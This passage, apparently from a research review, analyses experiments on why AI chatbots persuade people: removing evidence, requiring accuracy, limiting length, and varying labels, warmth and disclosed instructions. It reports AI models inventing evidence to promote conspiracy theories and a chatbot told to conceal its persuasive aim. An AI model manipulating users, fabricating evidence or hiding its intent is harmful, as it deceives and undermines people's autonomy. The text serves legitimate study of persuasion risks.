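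This design doesn't require the no-interaction assumption or a measure of the belief. But the 2 points, like any portion eliminated, may come from mediation, interaction or both. The new model may ordinarily seem more accurate than the old one (mediation), or its other features may work better at the level of trust people had before they read the statement (interaction). If many participants doubt the statement, the design will usually understate the role of trust. The information must also affect only the mediator of interest, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) note in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*.

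### When an instruction changes several channels

Dafoe and colleagues showed how often that condition fails. They asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described the country as a democracy or not. People who read that it was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mainly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. The two groups differed on all ten background beliefs the researchers measured. The descriptions were not information equivalent, meaning that they changed beliefs about more than the feature under study.

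Participants probably draw similar conclusions about an AI. They may infer from a chatty tone that it is less expert, or from a page of statistics that it is well informed. In the two-by-two example, some of the 6 points from evidence could therefore come from greater trust in the AI. An estimate of the overall effect of adding evidence should include that trust, but it would be a mistake to assign all 6 points to the argument channel.

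Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. Stating background details, such as whether the country was an ally, reduced the differences on those details and closely related ones but almost never eliminated them. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the country's government, which gave readers less reason to infer anything else about the country. In the story, a president either survived an assassination attempt or died, and the death led to a military dictatorship.

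An evaluator could adapt the last two remedies by giving everyone the same facts about the AI's developer and accuracy, or by explaining that a random draw chose the AI's tone. But the explanation might call attention to the tone, and participants may still infer something from the draw. In a study of subsidized childcare, differences in background beliefs remained even when a lottery allocated the places, perhaps because winners assumed that the firm offered more places.

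### Testing what a manipulation changed

A good check is to have participants rate every channel in every arm, including those the instruction is not meant to change. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (2020) describes a depression trial in which each component of the therapy targeted one mechanism, but all patients completed questionnaires on every mechanism. If a warm tone raises rapport by 2 points and lowers perceived expertise by 1, the effect of the tone combines a gain in liking with a possible loss of trust. A nonsignificant difference in expertise does not rule this out, so the evaluator should report how large a difference is consistent with the data.

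When an experiment varies evidence, Li and Gulotty recommend measuring both whether people received the information and whether it changed their beliefs (*Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*). If participants recognize a statistic but don't believe it, its failure to persuade them doesn't show that believable evidence would also fail.

Evaluators should use these ratings to check the manipulation, not as mediators in a regression, because their link with the outcome is only correlational, as *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (2018) points out. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) used simulations to show that the estimates also become unstable when the manipulation succeeds and the rating has little error. The rating then contains nearly the same information as the assigned arm, so a regression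 can't reliably separate the two.

Several manipulations of the same channel provide a stronger test. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, propose adding and removing features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. Suppose an evaluator tries two ways of making the AI warmer and has coders score the quality of its arguments:

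| Instruction | Change in rapport | Change in argument score | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give friendly explanations | +2 | +1 | +4 |
| Express sympathy | +2 | −0.5 | +1 |

From the first instruction alone, each point of rapport seems to add 2 points of attitude, and from the second, only half a point. If a is the effect of a point of rapport and b the effect of a point of argument quality, the two rows give:

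2a + b = 4

2a − 0.5b = 1

The solution is a = 1 and b = 2. This assumes that the effects are additive and the same for everyone, and that the instructions change attitudes only through rapport and argument quality. A third instruction can test those assumptions. If it raises rapport and argument quality by 1 point each, attitudes should rise by 3 points. A rise of 6 would suggest that at least one assumption is wrong.

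Reversing a manipulation can also expose a side effect. Dafoe and colleagues worried that readers might sympathize with a president who had been shot, so they wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. The estimated effect of democracy was similar, so sympathy for the survivor was an unlikely explanation.

Coded transcripts show what the AI did, whether or not participants noticed. Coders can compare message length and the number, accuracy and relevance of claims across the arms. Differences in the opening messages come from the instruction. Later differences may arise because people ask a warm AI more questions, which is an effect of warmth and not necessarily a fault in the manipulation. If the warm openings contain fewer claims, the evaluator should rewrite the instruction and run the experiment again. Adjusting for the number of claims in a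 regression instead would bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

### What AI makes easier and what stays hard

An evaluator can give an AI the same instruction in thousands of conversations and record every word it writes, whereas human persuaders get tired, depart from their scripts and may guess what the researchers hope to find. For experiments that use fixed texts, the evaluator can easily have a model write an argument in a neutral tone and then produce a warm version that keeps every claim, figure and source. Coders can compare the two versions before any participant reads them, and discard the pair if the warm one drops or adds a claim. But a fixed text can't answer objections, so the results may not apply to a live conversation.

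In live conversations, models often follow instructions only loosely. Gemini left manipulative cues out of most of its policy replies even when Google DeepMind's researchers told it to use them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to fabricate information barely reduced accuracy.

If the AI follows an instruction to be warm in only some conversations, the difference between arms will understate the effect of warmth. For example, if the instruction succeeds in half of the conversations and warmth adds 2 points, the arms will differ by only 1 point. The AI may have stayed neutral mainly with hostile participants, so dropping the neutral conversations could make the warm arm look more persuasive than it was. The evaluator should keep everyone in their assigned arm and report the 1-point difference as the effect of the instruction. If no conversations in the other arm were warm,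 dividing by the share that became warm gives 1/0.5 = 2 points, the effect of warmth in those conversations. This calculation is valid only if the instruction changed nothing else that affects attitudes, including in the conversations where the AI stayed neutral.

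## Weakening the argument to see how much persuasion remains

If an AI persuades mainly through its arguments, it should lose most of its effect when researchers take those arguments away. Researchers have tried this by forbidding an AI to use evidence, requiring it to be accurate, or making it write as briefly and slowly as a person. For beliefs and attitudes, the results mostly favor argument as the explanation. But none of these restrictions removed only argument, so interpreting the results requires knowing what each AI did instead.

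### Removing one feature at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, as DebunkBot's had. Participants were US adults who named a theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI restated the theory in one sentence, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They rated it again after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4. The first experiment had 1,290 participants in eight arms:

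| Arm | What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Disclosure | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Debate | They described the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Inform only | They told the AI to give accurate information, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
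| Short replies | They told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 |
| General statement | They left participants' own evidence out of the rated sentence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before participants described their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts arm clearly differed from the standard one. After adjustment for starting beliefs, belief fell 7.2 points less there, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 2.8 to 11.4.

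Disclosure and a debate framing may still have effects that the other arms couldn't reliably detect. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. For disclosure, the interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. The experiment shows that the AI doesn't need to seem neutral to have a large effect, but seeming neutral may still help moderately.

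A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). One message leaves little room for rapport to build, so most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on rapport. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that interactive messages on US political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

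Trust in AI may have contributed. Costello and colleagues combined data from the second experiment and two earlier ones, with 2,594 people in total. Each extra point of prior trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect, but the AI still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The researchers did not randomize trust, so this association may partly reflect other differences between trusting and distrustful people.

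### What the AI did instead of arguing

The no-facts prompt ruled out "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". The AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other arms.

GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers reduced to five dimensions. Compared with messages in the standard arm, no-facts messages scored 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence, 1.83 higher on stories and metaphors, and 0.58 higher on appeals to harm and empathy. Both scored about the same on rapport-building. In 91% of the first messages, the AI acknowledged the participant's emotions or asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims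 and first responders of 9/11.

The 7.2 points therefore measure the effect of replacing evidence with stories and sympathy. If stories persuade people a little, evidence contributes more than 7.2 points. If people who had just explained their evidence were annoyed by an AI that ignored it, evidence contributes less. The remaining 3.8 points don't isolate the relationship channel either. They include the effect of the AI plainly stating that the theory was false, and perhaps a point or so of the drift seen in the unrelated chat.

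The inform-only arm makes this result more convincing. Its messages contained about as much evidence as the standard ones but scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport-building, with no detectable difference in how far belief fell. By contrast, removing evidence while leaving rapport-building alone eliminated most of the effect. The rapport-building scores describe what the AI wrote, but the researchers did not ask participants how much rapport they felt.

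Costello and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis with the five dimensions as mediators. Each standard deviation increase in facts and evidence predicted a 4.9-point larger fall in belief, and the same increase in citing sources and experts predicted a 3.2-point larger fall, while rapport-building predicted almost no difference. The indirect effect of the no-facts instruction through facts and evidence was −11.1 points, or 69% of the sum of its indirect effects, so that sum must have been about −16 points. The two arms differed by only about 7 points, which implies a direct effect of roughly +9 points.

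The statistical model probably exaggerates the effect of evidence. Taken literally, its results imply that the no-facts instruction made the AI 9 points more persuasive in some way that nobody measured. The AI can probably offer more evidence against theories that are easier to refute, which would confound the relationship between evidence scores and belief change. The no-facts messages also contained so little evidence that the other arms may have had few comparable messages. The randomized difference of 7.2 points is much better evidence.

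### Withholding facts in two elections

Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). They then rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale. The effect is the gap in ratings between the groups who talked with the rival AIs, so a 10-point gap means each AI moved people by about 5 points.

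In both countries, some of the AIs had instructions to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning. The table compares the results with those of the conspiracy experiment, where the effect is the fall in belief during the standard conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect with facts allowed | Reduction without facts (95% interval) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 59% |
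| Polish election | 2,118 | 9.9 | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) | 78% |
| US conspiracy beliefs | 1,290 | 10.9 | 7.2 (2.8 to 11.4) | 66% |

Weakening the argument removed about two-thirds of the effect in three different settings, which is good evidence that argument matters for attitudes. The intervals are too wide to show whether it matters more in one setting than another. The share lost also includes any benefit that arises only when facts and a pleasant manner occur together, like the interaction in the two-by-two example, so rapport and trust may contribute more than the remaining third.

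A small average effect can also hide movement in the wrong direction. In Poland, when the AI supporting Karol Nawrocki avoided facts, it had almost no effect overall, but Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski. Among people who already support a candidate, a weak argument for him may therefore be worse than no argument.

In another arm of the Polish experiment, the AI didn't personalize its messages. This reduced the effect by only 1.6 points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so disclosure doesn't seem to have prevented persuasion.

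Lin and colleagues measured trust in AI after the conversation, which helps check whether the restriction affected only argument. Their regression coefficients imply that withholding facts lowered trust by about 3.4 points out of 100 in Poland, averaged over the two candidates (interval roughly 1.2 to 5.7). In Canada, trust fell by about 1.5 points, and the interval includes zero. The instruction therefore also weakened the relationship channel slightly. If trust matters about as much here as it seemed to in the conspiracy experiments, its fall in Poland would explain less than half a point of the 7.7-point reduction.

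The factual claims that persuaded voters weren't necessarily true. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots made more errors when they supported right-wing positions. Measuring how much false arguments contribute to persuasion requires a different kind of experiment.

### Requiring the AI to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure whether a conspiracy theory was true. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory.

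When standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. In a later experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

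The comparison between these prompts isn't randomized, because the researchers recruited the two samples separately. The average age was about 59 in one sample and 48 in the other. Still, debunking worked about equally well in both, so it is unlikely that one group was harder to persuade.

Part of the reduction came from the AI no longer doing what the researchers asked. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since belief rose by an average of 4.6 points overall, it rose by about 7.8 points in the rest. Refusals therefore account for roughly 3.3 of the 7.3 points lost, and weaker persuasion for the other 4. This split is approximate, because the AI may have complied more often when there was good evidence for a theory.

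The AI was less persuasive with the accuracy instruction, even though it made almost as many claims. Conversations contained an average of 12.6 concrete, checkable claims about the theory without the instruction and 12.0 with it, counting both directions. What the AI said, or how it said it, must therefore have mattered as well as the number of claims.

Accuracy may not be the whole explanation, though. Among conversations without the accuracy instruction, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the average. The AI can mislead by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion. The instruction to be truthful may also have made it hedge more or concede more to the other side, which would weaken its case even if each claim was just as convincing.

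Trust doesn't explain why the misleading AI was persuasive. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting a theory and by 0.37 after those debunking one. People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. But the misleading AI changed beliefs by 13.6 points and the debunking AI by 12.1, which was not a significant difference. An analysis of all four experiments in the same paper found slightly higher trust ratings for the debunking AI, so the direction of the small difference in trust is uncertain.

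### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* limited how much the AI could write but not what kind of argument it could make. On UK policy issues, AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than did 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

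The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a new experiment, the researchers compared the coached debaters with the same kind of AI and with a restricted version that had to write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before replying.

The models didn't follow the word limit reliably, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For instance, if the first half of the conversations averaged 60 words, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words. This brought the average length close to the debaters' without matching the length of each message.

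| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | About 4.6 | −4.1 points |

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. The interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of turns hardly changed, so early departures don't explain why the restricted AI lost its advantage.

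After the conversation, participants rated their partner on 100-point scales. The restriction lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. It lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points and of enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

The restriction therefore affected argument more than rapport, but it didn't isolate argument. If one point of perceived argument strength moved attitudes as much as one point of feeling understood, and nothing else mattered, feeling understood would account for 6.8/(11.8 + 6.8), or 37%, of the loss. Nobody knows whether the two matter equally, so the ratings can't determine the real share. The ratings could also be partly a result of persuasion, if people who were less convinced rated their partner lower. The rise in human-likeness shows only that people didn't lower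 every rating.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which one mattered. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections, and may get bored.

### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers believe that AI is more persuasive than people because it can make more claims. To test this, they regressed final attitudes on the logarithm of the number of claims and on whether the persuader was human. When they excluded the restricted AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (interval −3.0 to 1.1), so AI's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

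This is an ordinary mediation analysis with a measured mediator, so it has the usual problem of confounding. The debaters and the AI also overlap very little in how many claims they made. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies about 3 before coaching and 4.6 after, compared with 37 for the AI. The regression therefore has to predict how persuasive a debater would be with dozens of claims, or an AI with only a few, from conversations that rarely came close to either.

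Including the restricted AI improves the overlap and changes the sign of the estimate. Humans are now estimated to be 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. This may be because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, as the table above shows.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims alone doesn't explain the differences in persuasion. The coached debaters made 4.6 claims to the unrestricted AI's 37, which is three halvings, and were 4.1 points less persuasive, or about 1.4 points per halving. The restricted AI made 12 claims, which is 1.6 halvings and predicts a loss of about 2.2 points, but it lost 4.2. Either the restriction also reduced persuasion in other ways, such as by making the conversation less enjoyable, or the debaters had strengths that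 partly made up for their smaller number of claims.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average persuasive effects (R-squared = 0.89), which is not the same as accounting for 89% of the persuasion. If we treat the groups as 13 independent observations, the 95% interval for R-squared runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. The relationship was equally strong among the human groups alone, but there were only four of them.

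The earlier correlation between claim density and persuasion came from prompts that researchers had randomized, but these 13 groups differ in almost every way, including who the persuader is, how fast they write and how skilled they are. Coached debaters, for example, may make more claims and persuade more people because they are better prepared. When the researchers included both claims and words in one model, claims predicted persuasion better. This makes message length alone a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make skill or preparation less likely.

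Other evidence from the same experiments weakens two rival accounts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* linked Claude's advantage to its extremely confident language, but in these experiments the AI used fewer extremely confident words than the human persuaders did. In 71% of the conversations led by human persuaders, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, although the persuaders chose their approach rather than being assigned one.

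Even if claims cause persuasion, their number may itself persuade people as a peripheral cue, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a person. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R-squared of 0.75) than the total number of claims did. Participants also seemed unable to spot false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that their partner had lied.

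Attitudes formed with little thought tend to be less stable, so if people had responded only to the number of claims, the AI's effect might have faded faster than the humans'. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, so there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. But these percentages are very imprecise because the remaining effects are so small, and the interval for the humans' remaining effect includes zero.

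### Why halving the length did little elsewhere

In *Just the Facts*, an AI giving short replies remained at least as persuasive. That finding may differ from this result because the limit was much less strict. The short-reply AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, a drop of about a third. The restricted AI wrote roughly 350 words instead of 1,900 and made 12 claims instead of 37, a drop of about two-thirds, although the two teams may not have counted claims in the same way.

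A fall from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is a little over half a halving, so at 1.4 points per halving the predicted loss is 0.8 points. Even if we attribute the restricted AI's whole loss to its missing claims, which gives 2.6 points per halving, the predicted loss is only 1.5 points. An arm of 137 people is too small to detect such a difference. Its interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so it only just includes the larger predicted loss.

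The AI also determined what was cut when Costello and colleagues asked for short replies. It reduced rapport-building by 1.12 standard deviations but facts and evidence by only 0.35. It had already been given the participant's reasons for believing the theory, so it could go straight to the relevant evidence. At about 50 words per message, an AI may not have enough room for evidence even if it drops everything else.

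The topics may matter too. A belief that the moon landing was fake can depend on a few supposed facts, such as the flag that seems to wave, and one good explanation may weaken it. An opinion about a policy often rests on many considerations, so a persuader may need to raise several before one changes a person's mind. Another possible explanation is that the short-reply AI answered without an artificial delay. An experiment that varied length and delay separately, on both kinds of topic, could distinguish these explanations.

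### When the outcome is an action

The effects so far concern what people believe or prefer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the same factors also persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to get people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

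Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts and evidence about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies. In the first experiment, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points).

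Conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations with effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The correlations were 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight, but with so few conditions this is only limited evidence that the two effects are unrelated. For the eight conditions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The direct comparison of strategies is more informative because each strategy had about 1,000 participants.

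A 16.2-point rise in signing is large, and information was less effective only in comparison with other strategies, so the study doesn't show that arguments fail to lead to action. It also had no arm that withheld facts, so it can't show how much of the effect on signing would have remained without them.

One reason for the difference is that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Supporters don't need more reasons to agree, but they may need a reminder, a plan or encouragement to sign. Some of these work through the relationship channel or through neither channel.

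An evaluator therefore can't use a split estimated for attitudes to explain behavior. Argument may account for most of a model's effect on opinions about a policy but much less of its effect on donations or votes. This matters for Google's threshold and the EU prohibition, since both cover what people do. The election experiments suggest that the difference between attitudes and behavior varies by choice. In Canada, avoiding facts reduced the AI's effect on intentions to vote for Pierre Poilievre from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9, a reduction roughly in line with the one for preferences. But these were stated intentions, and saying how you would vote takes less effort than signing a petition.

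The kind of information may also matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a donation study in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to explain what individual gifts to Save the Children achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms they were asked about. The largest gap was in helping them plan to give, not in information. The AI may have done better on all seven, but people who had just decided to donate may also have rated everything about it more highly. About four and a half months later, when participants had another bonus to give away, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

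What people say in public can also differ from what they believe. In their final experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Three of the four models also increased belief in the theories when arguing for them, but none of the three significantly increased willingness to post in support of the theories. Debunking made people less willing to share such posts even when it hadn't changed their belief, perhaps because they worried more about being wrong in public.

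## Changing rapport, trust or the source while keeping the argument fixed

If researchers give everyone the same argument for a policy and change only who seems to be making it, or how warmly, any difference in persuasion should come from something other than the argument. These experiments have produced less consistent results than experiments that remove facts. Labeling the source as an AI has increased persuasion in some, reduced it in others, and often made no difference, partly because a label changes several beliefs about the source at once. In live conversations, the argument also soon changes, because people write different things to an AI than to a person and the AI responds to what they write.

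### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI instructed to argue against each participant's view wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

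The proposed explanation is that arguing strengthens a person's existing opinion, because each rebuttal makes the person come up with another reason for it. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. People may therefore have seen little point in arguing with an AI. Their messages to the "AI" contained fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position.

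Counterarguing may then mediate the label's effect on opinion, and the researchers tested this by manipulating counterarguing. Tomaino reports that the AI label's advantage shrank when they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and when participants read a message they couldn't answer. Consistent results from three manipulations are better evidence than a regression on the number of rebuttals, which would be open to the usual confounding.

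Each manipulation could also have worked in another way. An AI that can be persuaded may seem less sure of its facts, and a one-way message removes not only the chance to argue but everything else about a conversation. The four averages behind each result can help test whether arguing back protects people. If it does, encouraging it should make the "AI" less persuasive, and preventing it should make the "human" more persuasive. If the gap closed because the other label's persuasiveness changed instead, that would count against the explanation. Even with a one-way message, though, people can still object silently.

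In the live conversations, people who thought they were talking to a human raised more objections, so the AI presumably spent more of its replies answering them. The label's total effect therefore includes any effect of the changed argument. Only the one-way message had the same text under both labels.

### When the human label persuades more

*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* found the opposite effect of a similar label. In this study of 554 people, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot was labeled as human and by 7.1 when it was labeled as AI. It rose by 0.8 in the control group. The difference between the labels was 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2).

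The researchers then estimated how much of this difference passed through three perceptions of the conversation partner: whether it seemed neutral, whether it seemed to threaten people's freedom to decide for themselves, and whether it seemed to threaten their self-image ("threat to face"). The table shows how the human label affected final belief compared with the AI label, adjusted for starting belief. Negative numbers mean the human label weakened the belief more than the AI label did.

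| Route | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived neutrality | −3.9 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Threat to freedom | −0.8 | −1.9 to 0.0 |
| Threat to face | +0.3 | −0.3 to 1.1 |
| Direct effect | −1.7 | −5.5 to 2.0 |
| Total | −6.1 | −10.1 to −2.1 |

In the mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounts for nearly two-thirds of the label's effect, but the researchers randomized only the label. People who believed the theory more strongly at the start rated their partner as less neutral, by about 0.03 points for each point of belief. A participant who started 20 points higher would rate the partner about 0.6 points lower, almost as large a difference as the label's own effect on the rating, 0.68 points. The rating evidently depends partly on how much people disagree with what they hear. The analysis adjusts for starting belief, but people convinced by the arguments during the conversation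 would also have less reason to call the partner biased. In that case, part of the −3.9 points would reflect the effect of persuasion on perceived neutrality, rather than the reverse.

The wording of the replies may have differed too. The researchers used a prompt to make the chatbot's text sound human, with small spelling mistakes, less detail and no compliments. If only the human-label group received this text, the 5.9 points would combine the effect of the label with the effect of a plainer style.

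### Why labels have such different effects

Other experiments found no difference. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought it was a machine or a person. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the estimated difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that identified itself as human and one that identified itself as an AI was 0.00 scale points (standard error 0.033), and 0.018 (standard error 0.038) five weeks later.

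For written messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) suggests that logical, fact-based text is credible whatever its source, and that a penalty for AI authorship might appear if AI messages changed in style. If so, the label should matter more for an AI that relies on stories and sympathy than for one that cites statistics. An experiment that varied the label and the kind of argument independently could test this.

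The identity of the supposed human may also matter. Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to another participant, who would have no special knowledge of exercise, whereas the prompt that made the health chatbot sound human described the writer as an expert. An AI might well be more persuasive than a stranger and less persuasive than an expert. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the health researchers adapted that prompt from the study Dolan describes, which found no difference.

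People may respond to a source label even when its average effect is zero. Calling the source an AI could make them argue back less but also think it less neutral, and the two effects could cancel out. A small change of topic or audience might then make the overall effect positive or negative. An evaluator who uses a label to study trust should therefore measure perceived expertise, neutrality and persuadability in both groups, along with how much people argue back.

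### Revealing what the AI has been told to do

A label can also have no effect because it tells people nothing new. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to three versions of a conversation about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot was the same in all three, and its server never received information about which version a participant saw.

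| What participants saw | Change in attitude |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions before the chat | 6.3 points |

The AI label changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible effect. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, including those who saw no label. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a label on people who already know their partner is a chatbot, while Tomaino's compares people who held different beliefs about their partner.

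The disclosed instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the label alone. Participants also reported arguing back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They reported these reactions after giving their final attitude, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't claim that the reactions caused the fall in persuasion.

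In the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no clear effect. The intervals overlap with those of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, so chance could explain some of the difference between the results. The AI's instruction to hide its aim may explain more. Many honest people try to persuade others, but being told to hide it gives listeners a specific reason for distrust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the parts of the disclosure only together, so they can't say which part mattered.

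The policy arguments came from the same chatbot with the same prompt, yet about half of the effect disappeared. In earlier experiments, about two-thirds disappeared when the AI couldn't use facts. These shares can add up to more than 100% because evidence and trust can depend on each other. Suppose an AI moves attitudes by 10 points when it gives evidence to people who aren't suspicious, by 3 when it gives them no evidence, and by 5 when it gives evidence to suspicious people. Removing evidence lowers the effect by 7 points and adding suspicion lowers it by 5, which adds up to 12 points from an effect of 10, so neither loss measures the separate contribution of evidence or trust. The disclosure may also have created active distrust, so the 6.8-point loss could be larger than what trust contributed before.

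### Warmth and personal references

Experiments on manner keep the source the same and change how it communicates. *Personalized to Persuade* used a two-by-two design with 407 people in the UK. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 presented the same prepared opinions against the experts' budget for the fictional flood barrier. Its tone was either neutral or warm (with praise and emojis), and it either did or did not explain its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies (contextualization). The researchers invented the scenario and the opinions, so participants had no prior view of the project and could not check facts about it.

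Persuasion is the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on a 100-point scale:

| | No personal references | Personal references |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
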